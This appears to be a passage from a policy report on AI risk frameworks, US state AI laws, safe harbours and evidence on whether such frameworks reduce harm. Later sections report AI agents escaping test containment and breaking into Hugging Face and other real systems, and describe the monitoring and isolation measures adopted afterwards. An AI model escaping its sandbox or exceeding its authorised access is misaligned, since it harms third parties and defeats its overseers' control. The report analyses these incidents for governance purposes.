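| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI RMF | Nearly everything about the organisation | Specific tests of fairness, security and other qualities |
| Generative AI Profile | AI Verify | Many answers to the checklist | Singapore's software tests and a report |
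| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI Act, high-risk rules | Part of the quality management system | Procedures for each legal requirement, and reports to authorities |
| Code of Practice | SB 53's incident rule | Tracking and investigation of incidents | A different definition of an incident and a separate report |

A company moving between voluntary frameworks mostly has to reorganise its records and fill gaps. Moving from any of them to the AI Act takes more work, because a regulator can reject the company's case that it complies. The company's engineers may already have done the right tests, but its lawyers still have to show which test satisfies which article.

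A company should also check which framework a crosswalk starts from, because the crosswalk could leave out requirements that appear only in the other one. Microsoft started from the AI RMF and looked for matches in ISO/IEC 42001. Its crosswalk doesn't include the standard's clause 4.2, on working out what interested parties need and expect, but an auditor will still ask about that clause.

Crosswalks also become unmanageable as frameworks multiply. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* database draws on 47 frameworks. Comparing every pair would take 1,081 crosswalks, and revising one framework could make 46 of them out of date. MIT instead sorted more than 2,200 measures from these frameworks into common categories, including who acts, at what stage and against which risk. A company can use the categories to find related measures in many frameworks, but it still has to read each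 original text to learn whether the measure is optional.

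## When does voluntary guidance gain legal force in the United States?

NIST's optional measures can become compulsory, or useful in court, when a statute, contract, or regulator refers to them, or when a judge cites them in deciding what counts as reasonable care.

| Route | Typical wording | Example | Effect of ignoring the guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A company isn't liable if it "substantially complies" with a framework and meets other conditions | Texas's AI law | The company loses one defence |
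| Contract | A supplier must meet the requirements in a named NIST document | A defence contractor's $4.6 million settlement | The company breaks its contract |
| Regulator | An insurer may rely on a framework such as the AI RMF | State insurance regulators' bulletin of 2023 | The company has to justify its own approach to an examiner |
| Court | A company must take reasonable care | A 1932 ruling about tugboats; no known ruling on the AI RMF | An injured person can use the guidance as evidence |

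### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a short list of practices, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide. Only the state's attorney general can sue under it. The attorney general must first give a company 60 days to fix a violation, and can't sue if the company fixes it, documents the fix and changes its policies. Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for one it couldn't, with up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

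The law also provides a safe harbour, meaning protection from liability for a company that meets certain conditions. A defendant is not liable if it "discovers a violation" in one of these ways:

1. Feedback from someone who believes that a violation has occurred.
2. Testing, including red-teaming.
3. Following guidelines set by state agencies.
4. An internal review process, if the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised AI risk framework.

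Lawyers disagree about the fourth item. Greenberg Traurig and DLA Piper (2025) treat compliance with a framework as a sufficient defence. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* describes it as a condition, so the company must also have found the violation through its own review. The second reading fits the text better, because the words "an internal review process" would have no effect if compliance were enough by itself.

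Suppose an online lender finds that one of its managers has instructed its language model to refuse applicants from certain countries. If it found this by sending the model pairs of applications that differed only in nationality, it needs no framework, because testing is enough. If it found the instruction during an internal audit, it must also show that its risk management substantially complied with the NIST profile or an equivalent. (A federally insured bank wouldn't need the defence if it followed all banking laws, because the Texas law would then treat it as complying with the ban on discrimination.)

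The law doesn't define "substantially complies". The Generative AI Profile suggests more than 200 actions and has no pass mark, so the lender couldn't prove compliance just by counting the actions it had taken. It could have taken 180 of them and still skipped every one about bias, the part that mattered in its case. A sensible court would look at the actions relevant to the violation, but the law doesn't require this.

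The law also doesn't specify when the company must have complied, so the lender might have adopted the profile two years before the audit or in the week after it. Because the law refers to the "most recent version", NIST can change a Texas legal test without any vote in Texas. If NIST deleted the profile's material on harmful bias, the lender might be able to skip that material and still qualify. Ohio has had a similar defence for data breaches since 2018, but its law gives companies time to comply with the new version when NIST revises a framework.

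Stranger still, the safe harbour requires the lender only to discover the violation, not to fix it. A judge might well refuse to protect a company that found the manager's instruction and left it in place, but would have to read that condition into the text.

The NIST defence in the Texas law may also matter less than its publicity suggests, because the law's main prohibitions on companies already require intent. A 5-point gap in wrongful refusals between two groups is not enough to prove intent, so a lender whose only fault was a badly tested model would probably win without the defence.

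No court is known to have interpreted the defence. *Texas AI Law at 6 Months* (Driscoll, 2026) reported that nobody had been sued under the law by 5 June 2026. Texas sued OpenAI that October under its older laws on deceptive trade practices, according to *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (Smalley, 2026).

### California, New York and Colorado

The other three states with prominent AI laws give frameworks a different role.

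| State | Role of outside frameworks | In force | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | Large developers must describe how they approach using standards | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
| New York (RAISE Act) | Largely follows California | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Colorado (SB 26-189) | The state repealed its references to NIST and ISO | 1 January 2027 | $20,000 per violation |

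California's SB 53 applies mainly to companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). Each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the developer approaches "incorporating national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices".

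The word "approaches" in the bill gives developers wide discretion, and a developer could arguably comply by explaining why it found ISO/IEC 42001 unhelpful. The Governor of California (2025), however, summarised the duty as describing how the company "has incorporated" such standards, which suggests that it must have used some.

SB 53 binds a developer to the framework it writes for itself. Nolan (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of breaking the law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this and said the relevant wording in its framework was ambiguous. Whoever was right, the dispute shows a problem with letting companies write the rules that bind them, because a vague promise is harder to break than a precise one. A developer that copied a specific test from a NIST document into its framework would take on more legal risk than one that promised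 "appropriate" testing.

SB 53 also allows federal guidance to substitute for the state's rules on reporting incidents. California's emergency services office may designate a federal document whose reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. A developer can then choose to follow that document instead, and violating it counts as violating SB 53.

New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final amendments on 27 March 2026. She had objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* describes a compromise that replaced much of the bill's text with language from California's law. The final version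 requires large frontier developers to "implement, publish, and adhere to" their frameworks, in Davis Polk's words. The amendments also adopted California's revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A developer can probably use much the same document in both states.

Colorado came closest to making the frameworks part of a general legal duty. Its 2024 AI Act would have required companies that used high-risk AI to run a risk management programme, and whether the programme was reasonable would have depended partly on the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent. The Act would also have given a defence to a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with a recognised framework.

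Colorado's original AI Act never applied, because Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026, about six weeks before the original was due to take effect (Ropes & Gray, 2026). The new law drops the duty of care, risk management programmes and impact assessments, according to IAPP's *Amendments move Colorado AI Act's focus from risk to transparency*. It focuses on disclosure and covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. People can also request a human review of a decision, CFO Dive reports.

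Under the old Act, a lender in Colorado would have had a strong reason to work through the AI RMF before using a model to screen applicants. From January 2027, the lender will have to tell people more about the model's role, but the law won't require a programme to check whether the model is unfair. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2026) criticised the removal of "many important safety and testing requirements". This criticism seems right because an applicant who learns that a model was used in refusing a loan still can't see how it treated other applicants.

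### Contracts

A contract can bind its parties to almost any document. OMB's memoranda on AI use contracts to apply some of the government's rules to its suppliers. The clearest example of a NIST document becoming binding through contracts comes from ordinary computer security.

NIST's SP 800-171 lists security requirements for organisations that hold sensitive government information. It does not bind private companies by itself, but a standard clause in US defence contracts provides that the contractor's systems "shall be subject to the security requirements in" that document. Contractors also report a score, from −203 to 110, for how well they meet the requirements.

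MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 for its compliance with a NIST document in January 2021. An outside consultant told the company in July 2022 that its real score was −142, but it didn't correct the score until June 2023, after the government had subpoenaed it. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle claims under the False Claims Act, which covers false claims for government money. NIST played no part in the enforcement.

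The AI RMF would be harder to enforce this way because it has no score. If a contract required a supplier to "align with the AI RMF", the two sides could easily disagree about whether the supplier had done so. The lender from the earlier example would do better to require the results of named fairness tests, 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the credit model, and an accredited ISO/IEC 42001 certificate that covers the model. If the supplier didn't meet these terms, the lender could cancel the contract without having to prove that anyone was harmed.

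However, contracts protect only the people who negotiate them. A rejected applicant usually can't sue over a broken promise between a lender and its supplier, and a small business buying a chatbot subscription has to accept the seller's terms.

### Regulators

A regulator can give guidance force by treating it as a sign that a company is well run. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, whose members are the states' chief insurance regulators, adopted a model bulletin on AI. Under the bulletin, regulators expect insurers to have a written programme for using AI responsibly. The programme may rely on all or part of an outside framework, and the bulletin names the AI RMF as an example. More than twenty states have issued a version of the bulletin.

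The bulletin mentions the AI RMF but doesn't require any insurer to use it. The binding rules are older laws against unfair discrimination and unfair trade practices. But an examiner will probably ask how an insurer governs its AI, and that question is easier to answer if the insurer follows the AI RMF than if it invented its own approach. The examiner can then ask for the test results.

Supervision by regulators is probably the most common way the AI RMF influences companies that don't sell to the government. It is also the hardest to observe, since examinations are mostly confidential and a company can change its practices after a critical meeting without any public ruling. Regulators can adjust their expectations to a company's size and a system's risk more easily than a statute can. But two examiners can expect different things, and a company has few ways to find out in advance what its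 examiner will expect.

### How courts judge reasonable care

Someone who sues for negligence must show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused them harm. Voluntary standards can be evidence of whether the defendant took reasonable care, but they aren't conclusive.

The classic American case is *The T.J. Hooper*, decided in 1932. Two tugboats lost the barges they were towing in a storm. Neither had a working radio to receive weather warnings. Radios were not yet customary on tugs, but the court held the owners liable because an industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

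The AI RMF could play a similar part in a claim about AI. If a hospital couldn't switch off a faulty diagnostic model, a patient's lawyer could cite Manage 2.4, which calls for a way to deactivate a system, to show that the precaution was well known by January 2023. The hospital could correctly reply that the framework is voluntary and lets users skip subcategories, but this is unlikely to persuade a jury if the switch would have cost little.

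The AI RMF is likely to help a claimant more than a defendant company, at least where no safe harbour applies. Proof that the company had completed 65 of the 72 subcategories would suggest general diligence, but the claimant would ask about the failure that caused the injury.

People have begun to bring negligence claims against AI developers. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes claims for negligent design, failure to warn and negligent undertaking (taking on a task and doing it carelessly). But no US court is known to have used the AI RMF to decide whether an AI company took reasonable care.

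### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance rather than on an ordinary negligence claim. Unfair competition covers unlawful, unfair and deceptive business practices, and public nuisance covers unreasonable interference with the rights of the public.

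The complaint's opening paragraphs hold OpenAI to its own standards. They allege that OpenAI told the public it tested models under strict control, ignored signs that agents had escaped, and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". They also state that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. They cite no NIST, ISO or other outside framework as evidence of what was reasonable.

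This is a sensible way to begin, because if the state can show that OpenAI broke its own promises, it doesn't have to argue about whether a voluntary document applied to the company. The same reasoning could apply indirectly to outside frameworks. A company that falsely advertises that it follows the AI RMF may have deceived its customers, even though nobody required it to adopt the framework.

If the case goes to trial, either side could still cite outside guidance to argue about what was reasonable. The publication dates would matter, because the US agencies' key practices for incidents involving AI agents came out three months after the attack. The AI RMF and the joint guides on secure AI development were available well before it, though they contain less about agents that attack other companies.

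*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports an OpenAI spokesperson's statement that the suit seemed to single the company out over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified. The statement was made to the press, but as a legal defence it would resemble the tug owners' argument and face the same answer.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them. Such an order could make guidance binding in another way, since a judge can require a company to follow a named procedure and punish it for contempt if it doesn't. Texas goes further in its own suit, asking for a court-appointed expert who would have to approve OpenAI's new models. Four nonprofits are also using California's unfair competition law against five AI developers in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive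 Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026).

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides a conflicting state law, a principle called pre-emption. The Trump administration and its allies in Congress have tried to use it against state AI laws but have so far not secured a general ban on them.

- **By bill:** In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Acuris' *Texas Adds New Type of State AI Law to U.S. Regulatory Mix* describes the version it abandoned as lasting five years. House leaders then failed to add a similar measure to the annual defence bill that December. Congress had passed no general ban by early December 2026.
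- **By order:** In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and to withhold some broadband money from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this order works by lawsuits and financial pressure.
- **By lawsuit:** xAI challenged Colorado's 2024 Act, and the Justice Department joined the case. Enterprise DNA reports that a federal magistrate judge stayed enforcement on 27 April 2026. Colorado replaced the Act less than three weeks later.

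The administration therefore got much of what it wanted in Colorado without a final ruling. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) lists the federal efforts among several causes of the repeal, along with the EU's decision to delay its own rules. LawFuel considers it uncertain whether the replacement law would survive a federal challenge.

In a signing statement filed with the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* (2025), Governor Greg Abbott told state agencies to protect the state's federal funding if federal law later prohibited states from enforcing AI rules.

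Pre-emption would affect some references to frameworks more than others. If Congress overrode the Texas law, companies would lose the defence but would no longer need it, because the prohibitions would be gone too. Overriding SB 53 and the RAISE Act would have more effect, because it would end developers' state duties to explain their use of standards and to follow their published frameworks. Contracts would probably survive. Negligence claims might too, unless Congress pre-empted ordinary tort law as well as laws aimed at AI.

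Congress could also replace the state laws with a federal one that refers to the same frameworks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues against simply copying California's law. It proposes letting federal agencies set and enforce formal standards, including minimum safety measures. That would give work like NIST's more legal force than any current state law does, but it would also give the agencies' leaders more control over what the standards contain.

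### Do safe harbours reward paperwork?

The argument against safe harbours is that it is easier for a company to produce documents than to make its AI systems safe. A company can hire a consultant to match its policies to the Generative AI Profile and keep the result on file in case the attorney general investigates. The AI RMF calls for so many records that the file would look impressive. A judge with no technical training may find it easier to check that a fairness policy exists than to decide whether the fairness test was any good. Large companies can also afford better documentation than small ones.

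Defenders reply that a voluntary framework needs some reward, since otherwise a company that spends money on it is at a disadvantage against one that doesn't. The prospect of a legal defence may be changing the advice companies get. An adviser quoted in SecureWorld's *Texas Passes Most Comprehensive AI Governance Bill* told them to list their uses of AI, align with the AI RMF and "be ready to show regulators you've done your due diligence". The advice about being ready to show due diligence also illustrates the critics' point.

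A better reason for a safe harbour is that looking for problems creates legal risk. If the online lender audits its model and finds the manager's instruction, the audit report becomes evidence against it, while a lender that never looked has no such report. A defence for companies that search honestly removes part of this risk.

But this reason supports protecting companies that find and fix violations much more than it supports protecting companies that have adopted a framework. Texas already protects a company that finds a violation by testing, even if the company doesn't use NIST's framework. The Texas law's main mistake is that it doesn't require the company to fix what it finds.

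Colorado's abandoned defence was better designed, because it required a company to find the violation, cure it and otherwise comply with a recognised framework. A legislature that wanted to try again could start from that text and also require the company to have tested for the kind of harm that occurred and to have adopted the framework before the violation, so that it could not rely on documents written after the attorney general first contacted it.

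## Is there evidence that the frameworks reduce risk?

No known reliable study shows that organisations cause less harm after they adopt an AI risk framework. There is more evidence on whether organisations adopt frameworks and whether they then behave differently. But much of it concerns companies' own policies and promises, and little of it is about the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001.

### How many organisations use them?

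Nobody knows how many organisations use the AI RMF, because users don't have to tell NIST. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) calls it "widely adopted". That may be true, but recent surveys mostly cover AI policies in general rather than use of the AI RMF.

The largest survey is a 2026 poll by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security staff, described in its *Global survey of 3,400+ digital trust professionals reveals gaps in policy*. BriefGlance's *AI Adoption Surges, But ROI and Governance Lag in 2026 ISACA Survey* reports that 38% of organisations in the poll had a formal AI policy, up from 28% in 2025, and that 25% had no active policy. The increase is probably real, but a "formal policy" could be one page telling staff not to paste customers' data into a chatbot.

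Two smaller surveys suggest that thorough adoption is less common. Compliance Week's *AI & Compliance Survey 2026* (2026) covered 193 people in compliance, ethics, risk and audit. More than 83% reported using AI tools, but only about 25% had a strong governance framework in place. Schellman (2026) surveyed 525 US professionals and found that 74% said their organisations were ready for an AI audit, while Schellman judged that only 27% were. Schellman sells such audits, and a software vendor worked on the Compliance Week survey, so both companies had a commercial reason to find a gap.

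Official certificate counts are better for older standards. GlobalSTD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) lists 1,474,118 certificates for ISO 9001 (quality), 676,232 for ISO 14001 (environmental management) and 96,709 for ISO/IEC 27001 (information security). The survey covers 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001, which was a year old at the time.

Adoption is easier to check among frontier developers because they publish their own safety frameworks, which are policies for handling catastrophic risks from their most capable models. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) found that at least 12 companies had published or announced one by November 2025, over half of them that year. Six others, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), had promised a framework at a 2024 summit in Seoul but hadn't published one by late 2025.

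### Do companies behave differently?

The ideal study would compare similar companies before and after some of them adopted a framework, but nobody seems to have done this for AI. The three best studies compare what companies have published with what they promised, with good practice, or with their earlier promises.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments the companies had made to the Biden administration. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and looked for public evidence up to the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only in July 2024.

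The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences. The study also doesn't show what the companies would have done without the commitments. For example, OpenAI might have tested its models for dangerous abilities anyway.

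*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. A company that copied the best existing provision on each criterion would have scored 54%, so part of the shortfall comes from companies not adopting provisions that a competitor already has.

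Companies scored poorly on several things that government and international frameworks ask for. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which the AI RMF leaves to the organisation. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit, which ISO/IEC 42001 requires. The scores are based on companies' documents, so a company could score well and still break its promises, while a careful company that writes little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues disclose that their organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework, which came third.

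The third and most worrying study, Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026), traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of companies' safety frameworks. Of the changes traced, 75% weakened or removed a commitment. Zhu also checked whether companies disclosed each important change in their own accounts of the revisions. By a strict standard, they left 64% of these changes undisclosed. By a lenient standard, which gave credit for naming the subject without explaining how the commitment had changed, they left 30% undisclosed. By the strict standard, companies failed to disclose 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

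Weakening a commitment can be justified, since a company may drop a test that is no longer informative. The coding also relied heavily on a model from Anthropic's Claude family, and no second person coded the changes independently. But obsolete tests alone don't easily explain the finding that companies disclose weakenings less often. California already requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework. Zhu proposes also requiring a list of every changed commitment, which would take little work because the company knows what it changed.

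In the ISACA poll, 56% of respondents were unsure how long it would take to halt an AI system after a security incident, according to KBI.Media's *AI Adoption Outpaces Governance and ROI, ISACA Research Find*. The AI RMF has called for a working way to shut AI systems down since January 2023. Some respondents may have colleagues who know how long it would take, but the figure suggests that many organisations that use AI haven't practised a shutdown.

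### Do the changes reduce harm?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the effectiveness of frontier developers' frameworks "uncertain", for reasons that include scarce public information and the lack of standardised external audits. The evidence on whether the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 reduce harm is no better.

*Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) states that organisations adopting IEEE standards had 42% fewer critical AI incidents than the industry average, and cites "IEEE, 2023". The original study has proved hard to find, so the number deserves no weight. Even a real difference wouldn't show that the standards reduced incidents, because careful companies are more likely to adopt standards.

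*Why AI Governance Frameworks Are Hard to Adopt* (2026) had language models play the roles of staff at an insurer applying the AI RMF to two systems, a conventional model for underwriting risk and an assistant built on a language model. In the simulation, reducing risk was harder than improving governance. It is plausible that the same is true at real insurers, but the simulation isn't evidence that it is.

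Better studies are hard to do partly because nobody counts incidents consistently. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *NIST AI 800-4*, describe best practices, validated methods and even common terms for monitoring deployed AI as "nascent". People interviewed for *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) wanted incident trends linked to ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI RMF, but the available data may require longer evaluation periods than they would like.

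Serious incidents are also rare, so a study needs a large sample. Suppose 2% of companies have a serious AI incident each year and a framework halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference within a year, researchers would need about 2,300 companies that used the framework and 2,300 that didn't. They would also need every company to report its incidents honestly.

### An analogy: older management standards

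Research on older ISO standards offers some indirect evidence. In *Covenants with Weak Swords* (2005), Matthew Potoski and Aseem Prakash studied more than 3,000 US facilities that were major sources of air pollution. Those certified under ISO 14001 reduced their emissions more than the others, even after the researchers allowed for each facility's past record. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted ISO 9001 were more likely to survive than similar companies that didn't, and they grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

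The evidence for ISO/IEC 27001 is harder to interpret because companies don't disclose every security breach. Companies with better monitoring also discover more breaches, so a good security system can increase the recorded number.

These studies make it reasonable to expect some benefit from ISO/IEC 42001, but there are four reasons for caution:

- US factories had to report many of their emissions whether or not they were certified, so researchers could compare them. AI developers have no general duty of this kind.
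- A factory's main pollutants change slowly, while an AI company can release a model with new abilities a few months after an audit.
- Certification may reduce frequent, small failures without preventing a rare catastrophe.
- Outside auditors check certified companies, but nobody has to check a company that says it follows the AI RMF.

The last difference may matter a lot. A 2000 study by Andrew King and Michael Lenox found that members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme that had no outside audits or penalties at the time, were improving their environmental performance more slowly than non-members.

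### The test incidents of 2026

After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during tests in July 2026, Anthropic found that its own models had also breached real systems during tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report reposted by Rep. Lieu's office, describes a similar case involving Meta.

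Several documents dealt with related risks before these incidents, but the most relevant one came afterwards.

| Document | Relevant content | Had the companies committed to it? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | Testing models' cyber capabilities and control of autonomous systems | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had |
| AI RMF, 2023 | Evaluating security; being able to deactivate a system | It offers no formal way to commit |
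| EU Code of Practice, safety chapter, 2025 | Managing cyber and loss-of-control risks, including during development | OpenAI and Anthropic had; Meta had not |
| Draft AI 800-2, early 2026 | How to run automated tests of models | No; it was a draft |
| Key practices for AI incidents, October 2026 | Incidents while training and evaluating agents | It did not exist yet |

The general commitments contained little practical detail on how to isolate a test. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, calls the Code "very outcome focused", so developers can choose their own methods. The international guidance that NAAIMES published in the month of the attack leaves the configuration of test environments to other documents, including draft AI 800-2.

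A more detailed standard might not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI already knew it should isolate the test and had tried to. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident* (Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien) reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack, while OpenAI found no evidence of the escape until about a week after the attack began. A standard would have helped most if it had required someone outside the team to check the isolation beforehand and watch for an escape during the test.

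Some of the other cases look more preventable. OpenAI reported that Irregular, an outside testing company, had run evaluations that were supposed to be cut off from the internet but were not. The Meta case also involved a testing company's configuration error. Checklists are good for catching mistakes like these.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) lists the changes the company had made by 18 August. OpenAI had paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run of that kind was still on hold. It had also strengthened the isolation of its research systems and extended monitoring to all such training, and all evaluations, in which its more capable models use tools. If the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical boundary and staff can't rule it out within 30 minutes, they are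 expected to pause the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

OpenAI doesn't attribute these substantial changes to NIST, ISO or the EU, but its own Preparedness Framework does seem to have affected its actions. On 7 August the company determined that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the framework's "Critical" threshold for cyber capability, and it then required monitoring whenever Astra used tools. This is some of the best available evidence that a written threshold can change a developer's behaviour, but it isn't conclusive, because OpenAI was also responding to the Hugging Face attack and might have added the monitoring anyway.

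OpenAI and Anthropic also had the two highest scores in the study by Stelling and colleagues, and Anthropic had an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. A company with relatively good paperwork can therefore still have a serious containment failure. This doesn't show that frameworks are useless, since both companies build unusually capable models and test them for dangerous abilities, which creates more chances for this kind of accident.

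The incidents also show why researchers lack data. Covino and colleagues think the attack probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the California, New York and Illinois laws. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's exemption for testing before release probably covered it too, though other lawyers disagree. He points to aviation, where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as commercial ones. AI developers could use the same arrangement, because the most dangerous tests often happen before release.

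### Can standards keep up?

METR reported on 20 November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that AI's time horizon on its mostly software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If the trend continues for m months, the horizon grows by a factor of

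2^(m / 3.6).

The table applies this rate to the time that some documents take.

| Process | Time | Growth in task length at METR's rate |
|---|---|---|
| Public comments on NIST's draft about uplift | 90 days | About 1.8 times |
| NIST's first full zero draft, from the start of the project | 16 months | About 22 times |
| From the AI RMF to its Generative AI Profile | 18 months | 32 times |
| A typical ISO standard | 2 to 3 years | About 100 to 1,000 times |

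The comparison is rough because the rate may change and was not measured over the periods when NIST wrote these documents. A model that can do tasks 100 times longer also isn't 100 times more dangerous. But it may need different tests, because an agent that works alone for a day has more opportunities to do something unexpected than a chatbot answering one question.

*Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* reports that NIST's list of generative AI risks still has no entry specific to agents, though outsiders have proposed an agent profile for the AI RMF. NIST's guidance on misuse also seems to have stopped at the second draft, which is listed on its *Guidelines* (2024) page. In Europe, the duties for high-risk AI systems were delayed partly because the standards were late.

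Management rules go out of date more slowly than test methods. A formal standard could therefore specify who must approve a test and when the company must recheck its containment, while a testing institute could publish the technical methods separately and update them every few months.

Leaving everything to developers would be even faster. Anthropic alone has published nine versions of its safety framework. But Zhu found that most changes weakened a commitment, which suggests that speed has a drawback when companies can rewrite their own promises.

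### An independent clearinghouse

In the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a way to check developers' claims. They compare AI with cars, toys, aircraft and medicines, whose makers can't simply declare their own products safe. They also say claims about AI safety rely "entirely" on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies choose. This is slightly overstated, since CAISI tested GLM-5.2 without its developer's help, but it is nearly true of unreleased American models.

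They make four recommendations:

1. Create a federal clearinghouse, with direct government oversight of AI auditing firms.
2. Accredit auditors against minimum standards.
3. Fund audits through fees from AI companies that opt in.
4. Have the clearinghouse assign an auditor to each audit.

The fourth is the most valuable, because it would avoid the conflict of interest in ISO/IEC 42001 audits. A developer would pay into the system and the clearinghouse would pick the auditor. The auditor could then report a badly isolated test environment without worrying about whether the developer would hire it again.

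Independent evaluation of AI models already has some support. *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* (fathomai) reports that Anthropic has called for independent evaluators, licensing, pooled funding and safeguards against developers shopping around for a lenient auditor. The EU's Code expects developers of models with systemic risk to give outside evaluators free access (Fortune, 2026). NIST has also begun a voluntary service that tests models on data their developers haven't seen, though it initially covers only image analysis in quantum science, genomics and public safety (Defense One, 2026).

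Critics often object that outside scrutiny of AI costs money and slows innovation. An article in Tech Policy Press replies that people need to trust AI before they will adopt it widely, and cites a survey in which 54% of respondents were wary of it. The survey doesn't show that audits would reduce this distrust. A better reply is that an audit costs little compared with training a frontier model, though small developers would need a lower fee.

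Competition law is a more technical problem, because rival companies would be paying for shared infrastructure. Another article in Tech Policy Press, about a similar fund, suggests that an independent manager could reduce this concern. It adds that money isn't enough without clear requirements for assessors, such as a record of red-teaming and strong internal security. Few people can judge whether a highly capable model is properly contained, and developers can usually pay them more.

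The hardest objection to answer is that developers would have to opt in, so one with something to hide could stay out, and the clearinghouse would then audit mainly the companies that needed it least. Government buyers could reduce the problem by preferring audited models, but a company that doesn't sell to the government could ignore that preference. Compulsory audits would solve the problem but would be much harder to get through Congress.

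Political control is another difficulty. The Federation of American Scientists argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, and wants Congress to preserve the agencies' role in overseeing private auditors. But a president who can influence an agency could also influence how a federal clearinghouse accredits or assigns auditors. Fixed terms for the clearinghouse's managers and random assignment among qualified auditors would help, though the courts might not allow the managers strong protection against dismissal.

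More outside testing would create more places from which a model could escape, as the cases involving outside testing companies show. The clearinghouse should therefore accredit an auditor's test environment as well as its staff. The clearinghouse could also collect the figures that outcome studies need. Covino and colleagues want Congress to ask AI companies how many times in the past year a model used internally went beyond its authorised limits, and how many of those events they disclosed. If every accredited auditor reported both numbers in the same form, researchers could start to learn which safeguards work.
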